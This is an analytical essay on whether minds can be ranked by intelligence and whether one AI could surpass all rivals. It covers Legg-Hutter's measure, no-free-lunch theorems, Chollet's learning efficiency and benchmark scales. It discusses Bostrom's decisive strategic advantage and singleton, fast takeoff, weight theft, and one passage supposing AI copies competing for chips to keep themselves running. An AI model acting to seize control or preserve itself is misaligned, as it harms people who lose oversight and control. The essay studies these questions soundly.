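A machine can be the most intelligent entity known only if minds can be ranked by intelligence. Predicting how quickly it will get there, or how far it will go, also requires a scale that measures how much more intelligent one mind is than another. Some critics think intelligence is a collection of separate abilities with no overall ranking, and people who accept a ranking still disagree about how to put numbers on it.

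### Squirrels, calculators and people

Kelly (2017), a technology writer who helped found WIRED, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, because he thinks intelligence has many dimensions. He asks how anyone would rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. Zoologists have many measures for different kinds of animal thinking but no single measure for all of them. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which people can't do, though it is worse than us at most other things. Kelly expects that many machines will likewise surpass us in many ways, "but no one entity will do all we do better".

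His main reason is that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution. As a group, those machines can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person can do.

The comparison works less well for software. A crane can't also be a sewing machine, but a computer can hold a chess program, a translator and a theorem prover, and run whichever one the job needs. Choosing the right program and combining the results is hard, and may be a large part of what we mean by intelligence. But trade-offs don't make this impossible, and people face them too.

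The psychologist Charles Spearman found positive correlations between people's results on many kinds of mental test, and called the common factor *g* (Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007). That gives some support to ranking people by intelligence, but this support doesn't extend to machines. Legg and Hutter point out that a program made of separate tricks for number sequences, shapes and analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else.

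### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some critics think a general ranking of intelligence is mathematically impossible. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem about search methods, which look for the best option in a finite set by trying one after another. They showed that any two methods that never try the same option twice have exactly the same average result over every possible way of assigning scores to the options, if every assignment has equal weight.

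Wolpert proved similar results about learning, and a small example shows why. Suppose a program is given the first three digits of a four-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the fourth. For every string that ends in 0, another starts with the same three digits and ends in 1. Any fixed rule for guessing is therefore right for exactly eight of the 16 possible strings, even a rule that always guesses against the obvious pattern.

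This argument implies that a physicist would be no better at predicting an eclipse than someone tossing a coin. Its mistake is to treat all possible worlds as equally likely, when nearly all of them are noise. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 binary digits can come from a program more than ten digits shorter than the string itself. Our world, by contrast, is full of patterns, which is why ordinary software can compress a book to less than half its size.

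The theorems show that no method is better than another unless we assume something about which problems are likely to come up. Anyone who ranks minds has to make such an assumption.

### How specialized people are

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that human intelligence is highly specialized. In December 2025 he said there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, people consider their own intelligence general only because they judge it by the problems they can think of.

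Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he thinks a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people invented chess, science and jet airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

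LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, since he objects to calling the human level "general". He also calculated that human brains can carry out only a vanishingly small share of possible yes-or-no visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries a 0 or a 1, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. A task is a rule that gives a yes or no for each image, so there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 possible tasks. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, at 32 bits each, takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits to describe, so there are at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ possible brains, far fewer than the number of tasks.

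The calculation is correct, but it applies equally to every machine that could fit into the observable universe, so it can't be used to distinguish a person from a superintelligence. Nearly all the rules are also patternless and would be useless to follow. LeCun himself expects machines to eventually surpass people in every area where people are intelligent. His argument is a good reason to avoid the word "general", but it does little to weaken the case for ranking intelligence on the tasks that people care about.

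### Legg and Hutter's formula

The best-developed attempt to turn intelligence into a single number is Legg and Hutter's. They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the *agent*, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
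- μ (mu) is an *environment*, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to the actions and pays the rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent earns in that environment on average.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

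The set E of environments is infinite, so its members can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward using Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to success in making decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

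To see how the formula works, suppose that only two environments exist. In both, the agent repeatedly presses one of two buttons. *Same* pays for pressing the same button as last time, and *Alternate* pays for switching. A repeater always presses the left button, and an alternator always switches. A learner tries both patterns and keeps to the one that pays, which costs it a tenth of the reward. The last three columns give their scores on three reference machines, with the number of bits that each machine needs to describe *Same* and *Alternate*:

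| Agent | Reward in *Same* | Reward in *Alternate* | 3 and 5 bits | 5 and 3 bits | 1 and 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.500 |
| Alternator | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.451 |

The learner ranks highest on the first two machines, as most people would want. The formula generally favours flexibility. Legg and Hutter work out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

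They are less sure where a person would rank. Much of the human brain handles sensory information, so people might not score very high in abstract environments compared with some learning programs. Nobody can calculate the score to check, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

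### The choice of reference machine

The repeater comes first on the third machine, where *Same* has 512 times the weight of *Alternate*. The learner loses first place when one game has more than nine times the weight of the other, and a four-bit difference is enough to cause this.

Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine can change the ranking. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the machine, it can be as large as anyone likes. They tested the measure on AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. (No real computer can run AIXI, because it would have to perform calculations that no program can complete.)

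Leike and Hutter add a game that depends entirely on the first move. One opening move leads to no reward forever, and every other move leads to the maximum reward forever. If the reference machine gives this game 99.9% of the total weight and the losing move is the one AIXI would make, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that opens differently scores at least 0.999. They use a similar method to show that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the top as one likes.

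Some call the machines in these proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a machine to be able to imitate some standard machine with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

So mathematics alone isn't enough to rank minds. This is a weaker objection to ranking them than it sounds, because the proofs give almost all the weight to one absurd game. Economists have a similar problem with the cost of living. Which of two similar cities is more expensive may depend on what goes into the shopping basket, but Zurich is more expensive than Lahore for almost any basket that someone would buy. Likewise, we should expect reasonable people to disagree about how to rank minds of similar intelligence but to agree when the difference is large.

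### A system that is better at everything

If one system does better than another at every task, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. A machine that beat every person at every task would therefore be more intelligent than any of us on any measure of performance.

But the reply works only if "every task" means every task on a limited list, such as the tasks that people have some reason to care about. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment a computer could simulate and better in at least one. This is because, wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards the worse agent's choice forever and punishes the better agent's.

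Even on such a list, a single exception breaks the rule. Squirrels beat people at some tasks involving acorns, but hardly anyone doubts that people are more intelligent. In practice we tolerate a few exceptions. Suppose system A scores 0.9 on 99 tasks and 0.3 on one, while system B scores 0.5 on all 100. B has the higher weighted average only if the one exceptional task has more than two thirds of the total weight.

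A future machine could far outperform every person at all kinds of tasks. Present systems beat everyone at chess but still fail at some work that experienced researchers finish in hours, so whether they are more intelligent than people depends heavily on how much each task counts.

### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that measuring performance misses the point, because a developer can buy performance with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical details, his formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

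(skill reached × how unfamiliar the task is) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two players reach the same strength at Go, one after 4.9 million games, as AlphaGo Zero did, and the other after 10,000. If both started with very little built-in knowledge, the second is about 490 times as intelligent by this measure. A machine could beat every human at every task and still rank below us if it needed far more practice to reach that level.

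Legg and Hutter disagree. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. Their formula does favor fast learning within each environment, since a slow learner misses early rewards. But it doesn't lower an agent's score for knowledge it starts with, so a model keeps the full benefit of its training.

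Performance seems the better measure for anyone worried about who will hold power, because an opponent that needed a million practice games to become stronger still wins. Learning efficiency matters more for predicting what a system will do in a field with little data. A machine that ranked first in performance but well below us in efficiency might depend on people or slow experiments whenever it met something new.

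### Speed, and whether there is a highest intelligence

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one. He imagines a simulated society that runs faster and faster along with its simulated surroundings. The inhabitants wouldn't notice any change, except that the outside world would appear to slow down. People outside would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it, but nobody in either place would have become more intelligent.

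If a thinker speeds up and its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, up to a limit set by how much the observations reveal. A chess program, for example, finds better moves when it has ten times as long. But if two programs always make the same moves and one is faster, it isn't clear that the faster one is more intelligent. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence isn't sharp. A speed superintelligence would outrank a person in a contest with a deadline, but might not if time were unlimited.

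Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense also has a maximum, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. Hutter notes that this seems to rule out an intelligence explosion, but whether it does depends on the scale. Suppose perfect play at chess counts as an intelligence of 1, and a program's intelligence I rises steadily towards it. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the program's intelligence rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as I goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, and it reaches infinity when the program plays perfectly. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a perfect player isn't infinitely more intelligent than a nearly perfect one. But he adds that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide which one survives or holds power.

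A limit on intelligence would matter more if humans were already near it. Kelly asks what evidence we have "that the limit is not us". Hutter sees no good reason to think humans are near the limit and doubts that they are, but says he can't rule it out.

### The same progress on three scales

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, they would still have to choose which numbers to assign to them, and the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another.

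His example is chess, where the usual Elo ratings are a logarithm of a player's strength. If we ignore draws, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Suppose a program starts level with a player rated 2800, who never improves, and then gains 50 points a year:

| Year | Rating | Odds of beating the player | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2800 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
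| 8 | 3200 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 3600 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 4000 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear in the second column and exponential in the third, but has almost stopped in the last. All three columns describe the same games, and Ord thinks it is unclear which scale is right, or whether there is a right one.

This weakens Felten's argument that AI will improve slowly because chess ratings rise only linearly while computing power grows exponentially. It equally weakens any claim that intelligence is growing exponentially. When Kelly asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress, Kurzweil replied that adding each new level to an AI system's hierarchy takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so the number of levels grows linearly. Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an explosion. But nobody knows how much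 difference each level makes. If each one made a system ten times as useful, usefulness would grow exponentially even though the number of levels grew linearly.

The choice of scale also affects forecasts. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 50% to 75% in a year. If it rises by the same number of points the next year, it will reach 100%. But the odds of a correct answer have tripled from 1 to 3, and if they triple again to 9, the score will be 90%. Both patterns fit the scores so far, so those scores can't show which forecast is right.

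The systems stay in the same order on every such scale, and one overtakes another on the same date. The claim that a superintelligence would be the most intelligent known entity requires only that order. But "several orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale and defends it. The models of the feedback loop measure software efficiency, so this problem affects them only when someone converts efficiency into intelligence.

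### What present tests can measure

METR's time horizon looks like a natural scale because it is measured in hours, but an exponential rise in it can correspond to small gains on another scale. Ord compares the horizon to an engineer's measure of reliability, the average time a machine runs before it fails. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. It then has an even chance of finishing a job of about 13.5 hours, which is its time horizon. If the chance of a mistake falls to 2.5%, the horizon doubles to about 27 hours, and at 1.25% it doubles again to about 55. Over the same two doublings, the system's success rate on one-hour jobs rises from 95% to 98.75%.

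A system that never made mistakes would have an infinite time horizon, but Ord points out that it wouldn't be infinitely intelligent. It would only be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind.

The test is also limited in range because its tasks take people at most 16 hours, and METR warns against using it to estimate longer horizons. In June 2026 METR described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The test can show that a model ranks near the top, but it can't reliably measure how far that model surpasses the previous one.

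In ARC-AGI-3, a test in the series that Chollet started, AI systems play small interactive games without instructions and must work out the goal themselves. People can solve all the games. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the program around the model, also called a scaffold) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. ARC Prize considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models.

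Astra scores well below people on this test if we rank the model alone, but level with them if we rank the whole system that a customer could use. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since people also do better with a notebook. Because people can complete the whole test, it cannot measure how far above them a machine might go.

### Yudkowsky's line and Deutsch's universality

Yudkowsky has long pictured intelligence as a line with a mouse at one end, then a chimpanzee, and much further along a dull person and Einstein, very close together. He argues that human brains all have nearly the same design, because an organ that depends on many genes working together can evolve only if almost everyone has those genes, so differences between people must be minor adjustments. If he is right, the space above Einstein may be far larger than the human range, and a steadily improving machine would cross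 that range almost before anyone noticed.

The historical evidence for this prediction is mixed. In chess, machines took thirty years to cross the human range, from Mac Hack, which played in tournaments at about the level of a weak club player in 1967, to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. Progress in mathematics was faster. In 2021 the best language models solved about 7% of a standard set of high-school competition problems, and four years later a model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The pace depended partly on how much developers spent, which has nothing to do with the width of the human range.

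Whether that range is tiny also depends on the scale. A beginner at chess may have a rating below 1,000, so on the Elo scale the human range is about four times as wide as the gap between Magnus Carlsen and the program Komodo. Yudkowsky's argument is about the design of brains, where a small difference can make a large difference to results. That could help his case, since small improvements to a machine might also have large effects, but it doesn't give us a way to measure intelligence above Einstein's.

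Deutsch rejects the whole picture. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with enough paper can do whatever a universal computer does.
3. Whatever another mind does when it understands something is a program.
4. So people can understand anything that any mind can understand, and other minds can surpass us only in speed and memory, which we can extend with tools.

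The last step is the weakest, because someone can follow a program by hand without understanding what it does, just as a clerk can fill in a tax form without understanding the tax. Deutsch would answer that people can also invent their own explanations and improve them without limit. That may be true, but he assumes it rather than deriving it from the theory of computation.

A difference "only in speed and memory" can also be enormous. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person doing one operation a second with pencil and paper would need 32 million years to reproduce one second of human thought. Kelly similarly objects that arguments from universal computation ignore the limited time and memory of real machines.

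If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand every discovery a machine makes, given enough explanation and patience, whereas on Yudkowsky's view some discoveries might stay as far beyond us as algebra is beyond a chimpanzee. A correct proof that generations of mathematicians failed to grasp would be evidence against Deutsch, although he could still argue that they needed more time.

Deutsch's view rules out a quality superintelligence, but a machine could still rank first by thinking faster. A machine that worked out in an afternoon what would take the best scientists a century would not, in his view, have a deeper kind of understanding. Those scientists could learn everything it had found, but only long after the machine had put it to use.

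## Whether one system would surpass all others on Earth

A machine that thought better than every human would still have to compete with other machines. It would be unlikely to surpass the rest of Earth combined if its rivals stayed only a few months behind.

### Bostrom's front-runner

In his 2014 book, Bostrom asks whether the leading project would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for it to take control of the world. The project might then form a *singleton*, a single global decision-maker that no rival could challenge.

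Nick Bostrom argues that whether one system would surpass all others depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff. In past technology races, the head start ranged from months to years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. If AI went from the human level to superintelligence in a few days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began. If it took thirty years, several projects would be making the transition at the same time.

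Bostrom expects the leading project to have an advantage even if the takeoff isn't fast. Before a point he calls the crossover, a project improves its system mainly through published research and better chips, which also help its rivals. After the crossover, the system contributes most of its own improvement, and rivals don't have that system. The leader therefore speeds up first, and the gap widens. Bostrom thinks being the only project with strong superintelligence for a few months could be enough to stop everyone else from catching up.

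A project could also surpass all its rivals without using its lead against them. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't take over the world.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI could far surpass everyone else, in a series of blog posts later collected in a book. Yudkowsky predicted that within weeks or hours, one system would become "way the hell smarter than anything else around" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*).

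Part of Yudkowsky's case was that self-improvement might have a threshold. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every couple of minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died away. Two AI projects could likewise look almost identical until one crossed the threshold. He also doubted that rival AIs could trade improvements, since their designs might be very different. Similarly, humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees partly because chimpanzees couldn't adopt parts of the human brain.

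Hanson thought that progress consists mostly of many small innovations by different people, which leak or are sold to others. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sums up his view as a gradual revolution like those in farming and industry, where each invention gives other inventors something to build on. A gradual revolution could still be fast, and Hanson has suggested elsewhere that the world economy might double every few weeks or months after the next one. But he expected the economy to grow as a whole, because the leaders would keep trading with everyone else.

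The Industrial Revolution fits Hanson's argument. Britain industrialized first, yet in 1870 it produced only about 9% of the world's output, by the economist Angus Maddison's estimate. Hanson's own example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s built computer tools to make his team better at building computer tools. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing. His ideas took decades to spread, and most of the people who made fortunes from them worked elsewhere. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, since a better text editor doesn't make a team much better at inventing the next one.

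Hanson has been right about sharing so far. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and nearly all the leading developers now build on it, so an improvement to one company's model usually works in another's. Yudkowsky could still be right, because his prediction was about an AI that can carry on the research without people, and no AI can do that yet.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose that capability grows by a factor of *g* every year and that a rival follows the same path *t* years behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

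g^t

| Growth in a year | Doubling time | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5 months | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 5 weeks | 1.8 | 5.6 | 56 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 18 days | 3.2 | 32 | 3,200 |

The top row is close to the recent pace of AI software. At that pace a three-month lead is hardly noticeable, and it only becomes large if growth is far faster than anything seen so far. For the bottom row to hold with a new model every three months, each model would have to be 32 times as good as the last. (These are factors of effective compute, not of intelligence, but a lead in months doesn't depend on the scale.)

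Surpassing all rivals combined is harder than surpassing each one separately. If *n* rivals are all *t* years behind and their capabilities simply add up, the leader matches their total once capability grows by a factor of n^(1/t) a year. For ten rivals that are three months behind, that factor is 10⁴, or 10,000. Simple addition may overstate the rivals' combined capability, because ten weaker systems may not be able to do what one better system can.

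The comparison so far assumes steady growth. With the same head start, the leader's advantage grows if growth speeds up and shrinks if it slows down. In the earlier example, the first doubling takes three months and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is either 0.7 or 1.3. Suppose a rival starts three months after the leader, when the leader is already twice as good. With β at 0.7, the leader is about 21 times as good as the rival when the leader completes its tenth doubling. With β at 1.3, the leader is only 10% better at the same point. Whether one system pulls far ahead therefore depends largely on whether the loop accelerates, as long as the rival can't copy the leader.

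### How long leads last now

Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

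Some of these changes in the lead are too small to mean much. In Epoch AI's data for June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with margins of error many times wider than the 0.3-point difference. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 0.3 points is about a week of progress. If only statistically significant differences counted, some models would have led for longer.

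At present, a new AI becomes the most intelligent several times a year. If three rivals each had as many chips as the leader and trailed it by seven weeks, the leader would need to improve about 3,500-fold a year to surpass all three combined.

The gap is wider for Chinese models and open models. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also reports that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open model. When they instead required the open model to score higher, the gap rose to six months.

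Both figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the gap in hacking was four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten during most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest figure for hacking, six to seven months in October 2026. Because the two organizations use different tests, this doesn't show that the gap has started to grow again.

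All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If a developer has a much better model that it hasn't released, its real lead is longer than the index suggests.

### What narrows a lead and what widens it

RAND, a policy research organization, contrasts two views of how long an early advantage would last. In one, rivals erode the advantage through investment and imitation. In the other, the leader uses it to entrench itself permanently.

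The best evidence on imitation comes from companies with few chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). Ho doubts that such companies can make up for this by inventing better methods, since AI companies use most of their computing for experiments and the richest companies can run the most.

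Poorer companies can also copy methods. Within seven months of DeepMind announcing AlphaFold 2, a small academic team came close to reproducing it, though little information about it was public. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Researchers who change employers also bring ideas with them. But rich companies benefit from copying too, because they read poorer companies' papers and hire their staff.

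Training on a rival's outputs helps the follower more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way, while about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of a reasoning model's ability. The copy is usually worse than the original, especially when it is small. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, and a copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%.

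Ho guesses that training on another model's outputs shrinks a tenfold gap in computing severalfold but doesn't close it. A rough calculation fits this. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute should be about 17 months behind, but Chinese models have been only seven months behind on average. A seven-month lag corresponds to a 2.6-fold gap in compute, so something has made up for the remaining factor of almost four.

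None of these methods would help much against a sudden rise. Even a follower that learns exactly what the leader did must train a new model, which takes about three months, and by then the leader might have finished. Theft is much faster, since the weights of a model with 10 trillion 16-bit parameters fill 20 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about four and a half hours. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness argues that China has a clear path to competing unless American laboratories drastically improve their security. But a thief with fewer chips would match the leader only briefly, because the leader could run more copies of the same model and improve it sooner.

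Shared suppliers also make it harder for one company to pull far ahead. The leading companies depend on the same few chip makers, so none of them can equip itself with a secret new generation of hardware. A leader can also lose ground by pausing. If a company with a three-month lead halts training for two months over a safety problem, its lead shrinks to one month unless its rivals halt too.

Secrecy, by contrast, can help a leading developer stay ahead. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, whereas the 2017 paper on the transformer had described the design in full. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use also prevents rivals from training on its outputs, and can use the model to help develop its successor. Ho thinks this help with research is perhaps noticeable now but not decisive, and expects that to change within a few years. Hanson's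 economic argument still applies to some extent, since a company that doesn't sell its best product gives up revenue that could have paid for chips, but the lost revenue would matter much less if the rise lasted only a few months.

Rivals might act before one system surpasses the rest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. An attack on the leader's data centres would narrow the gap faster than copying would.

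### One mind or a million

A leading project would probably run many copies of its AI. If those copies count as one entity, their abilities add up in the comparison with the rest of the world. If they count as a society, its members are all equally intelligent and none surpasses Earth as a whole.

One way to tell a single mind from several is by how much information the parts share. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and we count the two halves as one mind. After surgeons cut this connection to treat severe epilepsy, one of the patient's hands sometimes responds to a picture that the patient says they didn't see. Linguists estimate that speech carries only about 39 bits a second, and we count two people in conversation as two minds. Copies of a language model that send each other text are more like colleagues than like halves of a brain. Copies that passed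 their internal signals to each other directly, or that all learned at once from what any of them experienced, would be closer to a single mind.

Sharing goals is different from sharing knowledge. Employees who know different things can carry out one company plan, and people with the same memories could still fight over a house. Someone worried about power might reasonably treat a million copies of a system as a single opponent if they all pursue one plan. But someone asking whether a mind of a higher kind exists would look at what the copies can understand together that none can understand alone.

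The boundary is also unclear inside a single model. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe a "society of thought" that debates inside every reasoning model. They see intelligence as social at every level and think the intelligence explosion has already begun, both in these inner debates and in how people and AI agents now work together. They therefore see little sense in looking for one system that surpasses all others, because "no mind is an island." This describes well how intelligence often arises, but it doesn't imply that all societies are equally intelligent, and one could still surpass the rest.

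*From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe, Legg, Hutter and colleagues, 2026) allows for superintelligence as either one system or a collective. It describes artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of people, and lists large collectives of AI agents among four ways to reach it. This standard is above the ability of any individual but well below that of humanity as a whole.

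### Humanity as a collective intelligence

Any rule we apply to the copies should also apply to people. If a million AIs count as one entity because they exchange messages and divide up the work, then a research institute or a large company is at least partly one entity too. Naam argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist in this form. His example was Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers they use for the next design. Intel improved itself this way for decades without an intelligence explosion, and its growth slowed as it got larger.

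The writer Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, extends the argument to the whole world economy. Even Intel is a tiny part of the economy that supplies its materials, power and customers. If a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, he expects that hardware and energy would soon limit their progress, and going further would again require advancing the entire economy. In a critique of another writer's case for prioritizing AI, he adds that intelligence, in the sense of achieving goals, belongs mostly to this larger system, since cars would be no faster and power stations no more efficient if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200.

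Vinding's argument is convincing about how much a machine could do by itself. A data centre without chip factories and repair crews would fail within years, while humanity could get along without any particular data centre. But depending on others doesn't make someone less intelligent. Einstein relied on farmers for his food, and this didn't make him a worse physicist. Intel is also an imperfect parallel, because faster chips gave its engineers better tools without making them more intelligent, and its competitors could buy the same computers.

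If "humanity with its tools" includes the leading AI, no AI can exceed it, because a part can't exceed the whole. The claim about Earth as a whole avoids this problem by comparing the system with everyone and everything else.

Other machines may soon make up most of that "everything else". UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in the world in 2018. OpenAI's chips alone could do the work of 20 million, by the estimate given earlier, if its AI were as good as an expert. Three rivals with the same number of chips each would add 60 million. The leader would then have the equivalent of more researchers than humanity has, but far fewer than humanity and the rival systems combined.

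### How well copies could work together

Adding people helps only so much, because people are bad at combining their efforts. A group of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs of members who might need to talk to each other, so organizations rely on managers and meetings, and a lot of information is lost along the way. New staff need months to learn the job. Employees also have their own careers to consider, so companies spend heavily on checking that they act in the company's interest. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm stops growing when organizing one more task inside it costs more than buying the result on the market.

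Copies of an AI could avoid much of this difficulty, since new ones start with everything the old ones know and none will leave for a competitor. If that made internal coordination very easy, Coase's limit would rise, and one AI organization could grow far larger than any human company before it became unwieldy. A leader with as many chips as its rivals combined might then get much more out of them than the rivals could, since competitors don't share their work freely. This is the best reply to Vinding because it suggests why one collective might outgrow the larger one around it.

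However well copies of an AI coordinate, they still share the same blind spots, and many steps in research have to wait for earlier ones. Rivals' AIs would coordinate just as well within their own companies, and perhaps across companies that formed an alliance.

Identical copies of an AI may also have different goals. If the AI's goal is to cure a disease, two copies will cooperate, because either can achieve it for both. But if its goal is to keep *itself* running, "itself" refers to a different system for each copy, and the two may end up competing for the same chips.

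## Whether greater minds exist elsewhere in the universe

A machine could surpass every mind on Earth without being the most intelligent entity in the universe, because another civilization may have built a more intelligent one long ago. Nobody has found evidence of a mind beyond Earth. How much we can infer from this depends on how common civilizations are and whether we would notice one.

### Older civilizations and their machines

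The historian of astronomy Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argues that most intelligence in the universe may already be artificial. He has three premises:

1. The oldest civilizations could be billions of years old. Dick assumes that the first Sun-like stars formed within about a billion years of the Big Bang. If intelligence then took another five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, the first civilizations appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. In our own galaxy, they could have appeared four or five billion years ago.
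2. A technological civilization lasts more than a century, and probably far longer.
3. Culture changes much faster than biology, and in the long run it produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

In *Alien minds*, the philosopher Schneider (2015) likewise expects the most sophisticated civilizations to be forms of AI, and mostly superintelligent. She argues that a society able to send radio signals is probably close to upgrading its own biology, a point that Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots* calls the "short window observation". On Earth, the first electronic computers came only about fifty years after the first radio transmissions. Her Nautilus essay *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020) suggests that the whole transition from biological to artificial minds may take a few hundred years.

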